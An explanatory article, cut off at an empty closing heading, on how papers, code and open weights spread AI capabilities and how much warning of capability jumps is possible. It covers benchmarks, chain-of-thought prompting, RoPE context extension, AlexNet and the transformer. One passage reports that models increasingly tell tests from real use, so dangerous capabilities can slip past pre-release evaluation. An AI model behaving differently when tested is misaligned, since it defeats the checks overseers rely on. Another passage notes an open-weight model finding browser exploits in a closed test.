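# How published research and code spread AI capabilities, and how much warning of sudden capability jumps is possible

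## What are capability jumps, open publication and warning time?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a capability is something a system can do, such as repairing a faulty program or proving a theorem. Researchers usually measure it by the system's score on a set of tasks. A capability rarely stays with the developer that first reached it, because other developers read its papers, reuse its code or download its trained models. This spread is called diffusion. A capability jump is a gain well above what the earlier trend predicted, and it matters most to people who had planned around that trend. The time they have to adjust is called the warning time, which runs from the first usable sign of a capability until the people or groups that matter in a given case have it. Publication affects both diffusion and warning time, because the papers and models that spread a capability are also among the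 main signs to outsiders that it is coming.

### How developers build a language model

Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that take in text (often images too) and produce text, computer code or commands. Each contains a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, describes how developers set these weights. They first collect and clean the data, then begin pre-training, the main training run. They feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The number of arithmetic operations involved is called the training compute,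 and it largely explains why building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but unpolished outputs. In post-training, developers refine the model, either by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Post-training needs much less compute than pre-training.

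An AI product contains more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers also write scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and work through long tasks. They can also let a model use more computing power on each question by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Models that do this are called "reasoning" models.

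A capability can rise at several stages, some of them after the expensive main training run is over. A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves a finished model without repeating that run. Its compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. Algorithmic progress is the wider term for better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used.

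A developer can also use a new model internally before releasing it. So the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) may be some way ahead of the public frontier (the most capable released models).

### The idea, the code, the data and the weights

A developer can publish any of these four without the others, and each saves a reader a different part of the work.

The idea usually comes as a paper describing a method and its results. A reader learns what to try and, perhaps more usefully, that it works, but still has to write the program, find the data and pay for the computing. How hard this is depends on the method. A new way of pre-training is of little direct use to someone without a data centre, while a better way of prompting a finished model takes almost no work or money to copy.

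Published code saves other teams from rewriting it and from guessing at settings the paper leaves out. Published data lets them train on the same examples, check them for errors, or reuse them on a different model. Trained weights save the most work, because anyone who downloads them can skip pre-training and run the model on their own machines or fine-tune it for a new purpose. No company can recall the weights once people have copies. But weights don't show how the model was trained, so a team that wants to build a better successor from scratch learns fairly little from them.

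"Open weights" therefore means something narrower than "open source", though people often use the terms interchangeably. A developer offers open weights by putting the weights online. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, holds that "open source weights" must also come with the code and the data information behind them. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that the final definition requires the developer to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The definition does not require the developer to release the data itself.

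Some releases include more than the definition requires. *Olmo 3* (2025) came with the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions of the model from every stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, meant to let others reproduce, audit and extend each step. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite for studying an experimental type of language model, includes 386 saved training states. Anyone can resume training from one of them or regenerate the data used at that point in training. These models are small (Olmo 3 comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights), and other developers will probably benefit more from the methods than from the models' capabilities.

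### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. A model's score can depend heavily on its set-up. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The foundation that runs the benchmark also recorded that figure, but only with an adapter for the provider's own software. The same model, with no retraining, scored 62.7% with the standard software, as EconoTimes (2026) reported. An observer who compared one model's adapted score with another's standard score could easily mistake the difference for a jump in capability.

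High benchmark scores also overstate practical usefulness, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the best overall benchmark results, met the standard the group sets for its employees.

Benchmarks also stay useful for measuring trends only for a limited time, because a test can't distinguish between weak models that all score zero or strong models that all get full marks. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a toy model. In it, a score of 95% on a nearly exhausted benchmark places a hypothetical new system only to within about 4 points on a general scale, whereas a less extreme score would place it to within 1.

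### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests

The general scale in that example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea behind it. Suppose one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C. Because both took B, a statistical fit can estimate how hard A is compared with C even if no model has taken both. With enough overlaps, the fit can place all the models and tests on one scale. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks; Epoch AI's overview of the index gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

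The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The fit gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and these predict the score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's methodology page compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score climbs from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models of nearly equal capability well, but it is useful over a much narrower range of capability. This is one reason a leap in a single benchmark score may reflect an ordinary gain in capability.

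Epoch AI treats only the differences between ECI scores as informative. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and compares the scale to that of an IQ test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compressing a model into one number is a simplification, but on benchmarks with more than 40 results, predicted and actual scores agreed well (an average R² of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect). The errors followed a pattern, with Claude models beating their predicted scores on a coding test and falling short on one that used images. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI has some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case ECI would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

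### When a gain counts as a jump

A new record is not a jump, since records are what a rising trend consists of. To find a jump one has to compare the score with what the trend gave for that date, and the most readable way to state the result is in months. By Epoch AI's estimate, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. Take a model that scores 8 points above the trend line:

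8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The model arrived about 7 months ahead of schedule, but that figure depends on the assumed rate of progress. At 6 points a year, the pace of non-reasoning models, the same 8 points would put it 16 months ahead.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a good test case. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave its score as 174. Epoch AI's trend line for that week stood at about 168, so the model was some 6 points, or 5 months, early. This lead is not decisive, because 174 was also the top of the range in which Epoch AI expected nine out of ten new frontier models to fall. Scores also change after they are first reported. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported 166 for Astra, and by November the figure was 169, a revision equal to two and a half months of progress. Bogaart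 and colleagues call the Fable result "just one data point", which seems suitably cautious.

A real capability jump can be of two kinds. A one-off rise lifts the trend line without changing its slope, so everything afterwards comes early by the same amount. A lasting increase in speed makes the line steeper, so the lead over the old trend grows every month. The two look identical on the day of a release, and researchers can distinguish them only by measuring later models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought both at once.

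In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examined a possible capability jump soon after it appeared. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, the company's Claude Mythos model appeared to represent six months of progress in two. Todd thought the most likely causes were chance or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain, but could not rule out a lasting acceleration. Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies, since it had been behind on Epoch's index, where outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend.

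Gains can also be confined to one skill. Lee's figures, which put general and subject scores on the same scale, show Astra setting a record of 170 in mathematics but scoring 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The acceleration that came with reasoning models may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI found it in measures heavy in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and so provide plenty of feedback for reinforcement learning. WeirdML, which allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no sign of the acceleration, though its data began only about a year before reasoning models.

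### Who gets the warning, of what, and by what sign

The claim that a capability jump came "without warning" means little until we specify who lacked the warning, what event they needed to know about, and what sign they might have used.

The developer is in the best position to foresee a new ability in a finished model, because its staff can test unfinished versions during training and compare them with smaller models. These forecasts can fail when an ability is emergent, meaning that it is near zero in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger or longer-trained ones, so early tests may not detect it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which means that dangerous capabilities could also escape notice when the finished model is tested before release.

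The public's warning of a capability jump comes from whatever has leaked or been published before the model's release. Trend lines give long notice of the general level of capability but almost none of particular skills. Company announcements tend to be more specific but come late. According to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, OpenAI announced two days before launching Astra that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability under its own scheme for rating dangerous abilities. That was far too little time for most organisations to do much. The staged release began with a limited set of organisations, which gave everyone else a few more days.

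Defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software, have a later deadline to worry about. A company can watch how customers use a closed model and cut them off. It has no such control over an open-weight model on somebody else's machine. Defenders can treat the closed model's results as the sign and the first open-weight model to match them as the arrival. The time between is the open-closed lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. (The conversion above would turn 8 points into 7 months. The two figures need not agree, because a measured lag counts the time between actual releases, which come in lumps, and the conversion assumes a steady pace.)

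The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, scored about as well as the top closed models of six to seven months before. In a closed test environment, GLM 5.3 has since worked out how to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

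## How can one published idea improve AI models that already exist?

A language model's weights are fixed when its training ends, but nobody yet knows everything the model can do. Its output depends on the text that comes before it and on the software around the model, and the developer can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. If someone later publishes a better way to ask a question, users of many different models can benefit the same day, without any change to the models themselves.

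Arithmetic is a simple example. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of calculation for each. If it has to give the answer to a four-step problem as its next token, it must do all four steps in that one round of calculation. If it can write the steps out, each step becomes part of the text it uses to calculate the next. So a model trained on many worked solutions may be able to write one but still fail a test that asks only for the final number.

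### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) showed how large this effect could be. People commonly put a few solved examples in front of the question they wanted a model to answer. In one of the paper's examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 more. The standard prompt gave only the answer, 11, while the new prompt first gave the working (two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11). The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. It answered 27 after the standard prompt. After the new one, it wrote out the subtraction and the addition and correctly answered 9.

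Eight handwritten examples raised the score of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Other researchers had set the previous record of 55% by fine-tuning GPT-3 on such problems and adding a second model to check its answers.

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it again for a final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each change. MultiArith is an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and text-davinci-002 was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to customers.

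| Added to the prompt | Model | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in eight examples | text-davinci-002 | 15.6 → 48.7 | 33.8 → 93.0 |
| Working in eight examples | PaLM 540B | 17.9 → 56.9 | – |
| Working in eight examples | Codex | 19.7 → 63.1 | – |
| "Let's think step by step" | text-davinci-002 | 10.4 → 40.7 | 17.7 → 78.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | PaLM 540B | 12.5 → 43.0 | 25.5 → 66.1 |

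The added sentence contains no arithmetic and no hint about the problem, so the ability to solve the extra problems must already have been in the weights. Kojima and colleagues called such abilities "untapped and understudied". They ran their GPT-3 tests through OpenAI's ordinary customer interface, so any customer could have done the same without access to the weights.

Wei and colleagues tried to find out why the method works. To test whether the extra tokens help simply by giving the model more computation, they had it write a row of dots before answering. This did only about as well as the standard prompt. Putting the reasoning after the answer also did about as well as the standard prompt, which suggests that the examples were not just helping the model access relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K. The model seems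 to need the intermediate steps in words before it gives an answer.

The method made most models with fewer than 10 billion weights worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical working. An 8-billion-weight model called LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K. A researcher who had tried the idea only on small models would probably have dropped it. Kojima and colleagues also found no benefit on common-sense questions, and one of their larger gains is misleading. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8%, but rewording the request for the final answer raised it to 54.3% without any reasoning. The arithmetic gains held up under this check, with the MultiArith score still rising from 22.7% to 79.3%.

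The StrategyQA result also shows how easily a tester can underestimate a model. In an even better example, Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them could not write a prompt that worked, despite their best efforts, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. If the third had not tried, they might reasonably have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

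### How LLaMA models came to read longer texts

Applying some published ideas requires access to the model's inner workings. In June 2023 hobbyists and researchers had this access to LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, because they had the weights and were running the models on their own machines. LLaMA's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, and it broke down on anything longer. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). On a collection of books, the smallest LLaMA scored 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096, comparable to an untrained model.

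Further training on longer texts extended the usable context window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens, even after more than 10,000 steps.

The cause lay in how LLaMA keeps track of word order. To decide how much attention one token should pay to another, the model compares two lists of numbers, 128 in each for the smallest LLaMA. A method called rotary position embedding (RoPE) treats each list as 64 pairs, and each pair as a point on a plane. It turns every point around the centre by an angle that grows with the token's position in the text:

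angle of pair j at position m = m × b^(−2j/d)

Here d is the length of the list (128), j runs from 0 to 63, and b is a constant called the base, which is 10,000 in LLaMA. The comparison depends only on the difference between two tokens' angles, and so only on the distance between the tokens.

The pairs turn at different speeds. The fastest turns one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a circle about every six tokens. The slowest needs about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle, so it turns only about 14 degrees over the 2,048 positions used in LLaMA's training. At position 8,192 it would reach 54 degrees, far larger than any angle it reached in training.

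A hobbyist known as kaiokendev, working on a model called SuperHOT, and Chen and colleagues at Meta found the same solution at almost the same time. Both used linear interpolation, which squeezes the longer text into the old range of positions. To go from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, they divided every position by 4, so that the last token is at 2,048 and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. Chen and colleagues learned of kaiokendev's post just before releasing their paper, and acknowledged it there.

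The squeezed model still needed some fine-tuning, but far less than before. After 1,000 steps, the smallest LLaMA reached a perplexity of 6.95 at 8,192 tokens, compared with 7.69 after 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues extended the context to as many as 32,768 tokens this way and found that the choice of training text hardly mattered. They suggest that the model was only adapting to the new positions, not acquiring new knowledge.

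Within days came a further improvement. A pseudonymous Reddit user, bloc97, posted *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, which explained what was wrong with dividing everything by 4. The fastest pair would now turn by 14 degrees per token where it used to turn by 57, and the model relies on this pair to tell neighbouring words apart. bloc97 proposed to leave the positions alone and change the base. ("NTK" stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, which suggested that the fast pairs mattered.)

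The formula follows from two requirements. The fastest pair (j = 0) should keep its speed, which it does under any base, since any number to the power of 0 is 1. The slowest pair should turn s times more slowly, where s is the factor by which the text is longer. Its speed is b^(−(d−2)/d), so the new base b′ must satisfy

b′^((d−2)/d) = s · b^((d−2)/d)

and raising both sides to the power d/(d−2) gives

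b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

For LLaMA and a fourfold extension:

b′ = 10,000 × 4^(128/126) ≈ 40,900

With this base, the slowest pair reaches 14 degrees at position 8,192 instead of 2,048, and the fastest still moves by 57 degrees per token. The pairs in between slow down by intermediate amounts.

The change took three lines of code. According to the post, bloc97 thought of the formula "during lunch" and had neither the time nor the money to try fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, the smallest LLaMA handled 4,096 tokens with little loss. As a demonstration, bloc97 gave a larger LLaMA variant most of Chen and colleagues' paper, over 6,000 tokens, and asked questions about it. The model gave the correct number of training steps but produced nonsense when asked about the paper's main theoretical result, a factor of about 600.

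Jianlin Su, lead author of the original paper on rotary embeddings, ran an independent test. In *Transformer Path to Upgrade*, Su (2023) took a model trained on texts of 512 tokens and gave it texts eight times as long, with no fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 49% at 512 tokens. On the longer texts, its accuracy was 23% with no change, 14% with linear interpolation and 39% with bloc97's formula.

Su also offered a more intuitive explanation. Suppose a machine has learned to compare three-digit numbers and now has to handle 1,749. Halving every number gives 874.5, which fits but crowds all the new detail into the last digit. Writing the number in base 16 also takes only three digits (6, 13 and 5), and the rules for comparing numbers stay the same. The machine only has to handle digits somewhat larger than 9. RoPE works much like the digits of a number, and raising b is equivalent to using a larger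 base.

### From a Reddit post to other developers' models

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) point out in *YaRN* that the formula pushes some of the middle pairs slightly past the angles they had in training. So in practice a user has to set s higher than the extension they want and find the best value by trial and error. A programmer called jxy reported that, in limited tests of mid-sized LLaMA models, a base of 40,000, nominally enough for about 8,000 tokens, gave a usable window of roughly 5,300. The research group EleutherAI noted on its blog that bloc97's method beats linear interpolation without fine-tuning but does worse after fine-tuning.

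None of this slowed the idea's spread much. jxy's tests were part of *Implement customizable RoPE*, a proposed change to llama.cpp, which runs language models on personal computers. The proposal cited kaiokendev, Chen and colleagues, and bloc97, and let users set the base and the squeezing factor. The maintainer, Georgi Gerganov, hesitated because new techniques were "popping up by the hour", then accepted the change on 15 July 2023, about two weeks after bloc97's post. Meanwhile, hobbyists had released SuperHOT versions of at least 13 LLaMA variants, each with a window of 8,000 tokens.

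Larger developers followed in August. Meta's Code Llama programming models used a base of 1,000,000 and were fine-tuned on sequences of 16,384 tokens, according to *Code Llama* (2023). Peng and colleagues count this as a case of bloc97's method. They may be right, but they aren't neutral, since one of the contact addresses on their paper begins with "bloc". Meta had its own name for the technique and chose the base by hand, and changing one constant is simple enough that its engineers could have thought of it themselves. The link is clearer for Qwen 7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the time the YaRN paper appeared, around the start of September, Qwen 7B was using "Dynamic NTK", a variant from another Reddit post that adjusts s as the text grows.

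Peng and colleagues then combined the improvements. Their method, YaRN, leaves alone any pair that turned more than 32 times over the original window, fully interpolates those that turned less than once, and blends the two in between. It also slightly adjusts how sharply the model concentrates its attention. They extended the window of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, from 4,096 tokens to about 131,000 with 600 steps of fine-tuning. This took the equivalent of 384 hours on a single high-end chip, compared with the 6,400 they gave for Code Llama. Ordinary performance fell slightly, with the 13-billion-weight model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, dropping from 55.8% to 51.9%.

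The idea that started as a Reddit post became a conference paper when *YaRN* appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers are still building on it. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports better results on texts longer than those in training. Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* takes a different approach to finished models and treats position information as necessary only during training.

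A model with a longer context window may not be able to use all of it. In one of Meta's tests, the smallest Code Llama had to retrieve a value from a 24,000-token prompt. It succeeded 86% of the time when the value was at either of two of the positions tested, but only 3% of the time when it was at a third.

### Measuring an enhancement in training compute

Chain-of-thought prompting raises scores on mathematics, and RoPE scaling makes longer texts readable. To compare such different gains, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into training compute. Their procedure has four steps:

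1. Measure the performance of a model that took an amount of training compute C.
2. Measure it again with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need for the same score.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

On GSM8K, the version of PaLM with 62 billion weights scored 29.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, while the version with 540 billion scored 17.9% without it. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 540 ÷ 62 ≈ 9 times as much compute to train. By this estimate, the prompt helped at least as much as a ninefold increase in training compute.

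Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types and estimated gains and costs for examples of each. A selection:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Computing per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a small model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
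| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that writes, tests and revises code | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | 80 times |
| Choice of solution | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

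Most of the enhancements studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. The one-time cost was typically below 1% of the cost of training, and sometimes below 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 0.01% would be $5,000. A university group or a determined individual could therefore afford many of these enhancements. Running costs can be much higher, as the last column shows, but they matter less to someone who needs a dangerous answer only once. The cost estimates leave out human work, which for one method meant labelling 800,000 reasoning steps.

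The overall pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from the papers that introduced the enhancements, whose writers had reason to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good. Some of the models were also poor points of comparison. The largest PaLM model was trained too little for its size, so it performed worse than it should have for the compute used, and the ninefold figure is probably too high. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for chain-of-thought prompting with newer models, the gains were smaller.

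A more basic problem is that any improvement looks enormous when extra training compute barely helps with a task. One of Davidson and colleagues' methods gave a gain of 1,200,000 for a combination of two enhancements on a mathematics benchmark, a figure they consider implausible. The measure can't be applied to some agents, because no model of any size could do the task without the scaffolding. The gains from several enhancements also can't be multiplied together. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish quickly when enhancements serve the same task, but they had too little data to tell.

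They also studied the models of 2023. Developers have since built some of these gains into the models themselves. For example, companies train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and these models write out their steps without being asked. The software around a model can still make a large difference, as the adapter did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But that is only one benchmark, and when a gain ends just short of a perfect score, it is hard to express as an equivalent increase in compute.

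### Why a safety test can go out of date

Many plans for governing AI depend on testing a model for dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards to match. But a test can miss a capability that a new prompting method later brings out, as chain-of-thought prompting did with arithmetic. Suppose multi-step arithmetic were dangerous, and models had to score below 50% on the MultiArith benchmark to pass. Tested with plain questions in the spring of 2022, text-davinci-002 would have passed with a score of 17.7%. By the end of May, anyone could raise its score to 78.7% by adding one sentence to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

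An examiner who had kept up with the literature would have done better, since Wei and colleagues' method was public in January and brought the model to 93%. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing with the best enhancements available. They also advise treating every result as a lower bound, because enhancements not yet invented could raise it, and leaving a safety buffer by starting precautions well below the level of real concern. They cite a policy Anthropic adopted in 2023, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

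In 2022, such a buffer with a 10% trigger would have flagged text-davinci-002's arithmetic, since the model already scored 17.7% on MultiArith and 10.4% on GSM8K. (The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's 10% refers to repeated attempts at one task.) But Kojima and colleagues also had the model join the last letters of four words. It got 0.2% right when it answered directly and 57.6% when prompted with "Let's think step by step". No buffer based on the initial score would have caught that, unless it treated every failure as a potential success. A buffer helps when a model can already do a task slightly, but it offers much less protection when the model has an ability that the test barely detects.

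Nobody knows how large the buffer should be, either. Davidson and colleagues would like to find an upper limit on how much all enhancements together can improve a given model, but nobody has found one. Without it, a developer has to weigh the risk that a later paper will unexpectedly make its model dangerous against the downside of restricting a model that may never become dangerous.

A developer's options after release depend on who holds the weights. The provider of a closed model can retest it whenever an important method appears, and restrict access if the result is bad. Periodic tests might come too late, so it makes sense to let publications trigger some of them. If the weights are open, the developer can retest the model but can only warn people of the danger. Rules for large training runs wouldn't cover these improvements, because a new prompt involves no training and most fine-tuning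 uses too little compute for the rules to apply.

Prompting techniques give outsiders almost no warning, since the paper that reveals the new capability also contains the instructions for using it. The LLaMA case took a few weeks longer. In early June 2023, an examiner could have correctly reported that LLaMA was useless on a 6,000-token document. By mid-July, users could overcome that limit by typing two numbers on a command line.

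## How fast have published training methods spread to other developers?

Unlike a better prompt, which works on existing models, a new network design or training algorithm has no effect until somebody trains a model with it. Some training methods have spread slowly, as one might expect, since training takes data, chips and often months of work. Others reached rival developers within days of a convincing result, although the underlying idea had often been public for years by then.

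### AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, its makers ran a yearly contest in which programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories the main object in a picture belonged to. The winning programs got 28.2% of pictures wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Both programs relied heavily on hand-designed visual features.

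In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto cut the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest to 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) describes their program, a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Such a network slides the same small pattern detectors over the whole image and learns from examples which patterns to detect. AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million images. Training took five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025).

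AlexNet's 15.3% error rate slightly overstates the network's accuracy, because it came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of images. A single network trained only on the contest data had an error rate of 18.2%. Five of them together had 16.4%, which was still almost ten points lower than the runner-up's.

Other groups caught up in about a year. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. Nine of the 18 teams they list in that year's classification task beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. The University of Oxford's group cut its error from 27.0% to 15.2% in one year, and the University of Amsterdam's group from 29.6% to 14.3%. The winner, Clarifai, reached 11.7% and used dropout, a technique from AlexNet that switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't depend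 too much on any of them.

Published code helped, though it was incomplete. Krizhevsky and colleagues had put their GPU routines online as cuda-convnet, but the network files they pointed to there were for a smaller, four-layer network trained on different images, not for AlexNet. The project's page lists support for training on several GPUs as a new feature in July 2014, long after most competitors had switched. Other developers managed without the original 2012 program for 12 years, until the Computer History Museum released it in March 2025 after five years of negotiations involving Google, which had bought the researchers' company.

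Convolutional networks were not new in 2012. Researchers had trained them to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. In 2011 a Swiss group's network, DanNet, won four image recognition contests using GPUs, but on smaller datasets, and Hsu writes that these results did not change the field. The three researchers recall in the prologue to a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method, because it used neural networks. Most specialists thought that vision systems had to be carefully designed by hand. They changed their minds because of a very large gain on a test they already respected, which had become possible only with ImageNet's data and cheap GPUs.

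### The transformer

In 2017 most translation programs were recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary. The calculation for the fiftieth word can't start before the forty-ninth is finished, so much of a GPU's capacity to do thousands of calculations at once goes unused. Information about an early word can also be lost during the many updates before a later one.

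Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept a component called attention and dropped the recurrence. In their network, the transformer, every word gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a word's query with every word's key, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

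Q, K and V hold the lists for all the words, d is the length of a key, and softmax produces the shares. In the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", an example from the Google blog post *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), "bank" can take a large share of its new meaning directly from "river". All the comparisons can run at the same time.

On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The previous best was 26.4, from a combination of several convolutional models that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. The smaller transformer also beat that score, with 27.3, and took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, about 23 times fewer. The results were weaker on English-to-French translation, where the smaller transformer scored below several older systems and the larger one beat the best combination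 by only half a point.

The transformer paper appeared on 12 June 2017, and Google released the code a week later. *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library* (Kaiser, 2017) reports that a small transformer reached 24.9 BLEU after one day on a single GPU. Google's earlier translation system had needed a day on 96 GPUs to reach 24.6. The release included data preparation scripts and working settings, so a student with one good graphics card could reproduce something close to the previous state of the art.

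The transformer took another year to change language processing as a whole. OpenAI announced its first GPT model on 11 June 2018. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next word in over 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it for each task they tested (*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*). The model set records on 9 of 12 tasks and scored 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of language tests on which the previous best was 68.9. Pre-training already existed, but the closest earlier work used recurrent networks, which were worse at connecting distant parts of a text.

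Google responded to GPT in October 2018 with *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a transformer trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap, where GPT could use only the text to the left. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE. A smaller version, deliberately made the same size as GPT, beat GPT by 4.5 points on average, though it had also trained on about four times as much text. Devlin and colleagues released the code and the weights, and anyone starting from those weights could reproduce all the paper's results in at most an hour on one chip rented from Google.

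OpenAI adopted Google's transformer after 12 months, and Google adopted OpenAI's addition to it four months later. By then the transformer was so commonly used that Devlin and colleagues left out a full description of it. The first interval was longer partly because OpenAI had to find a new use for a design built for translation, and published code could not supply that use.

### DeepSeek-R1 and reasoning by reinforcement learning

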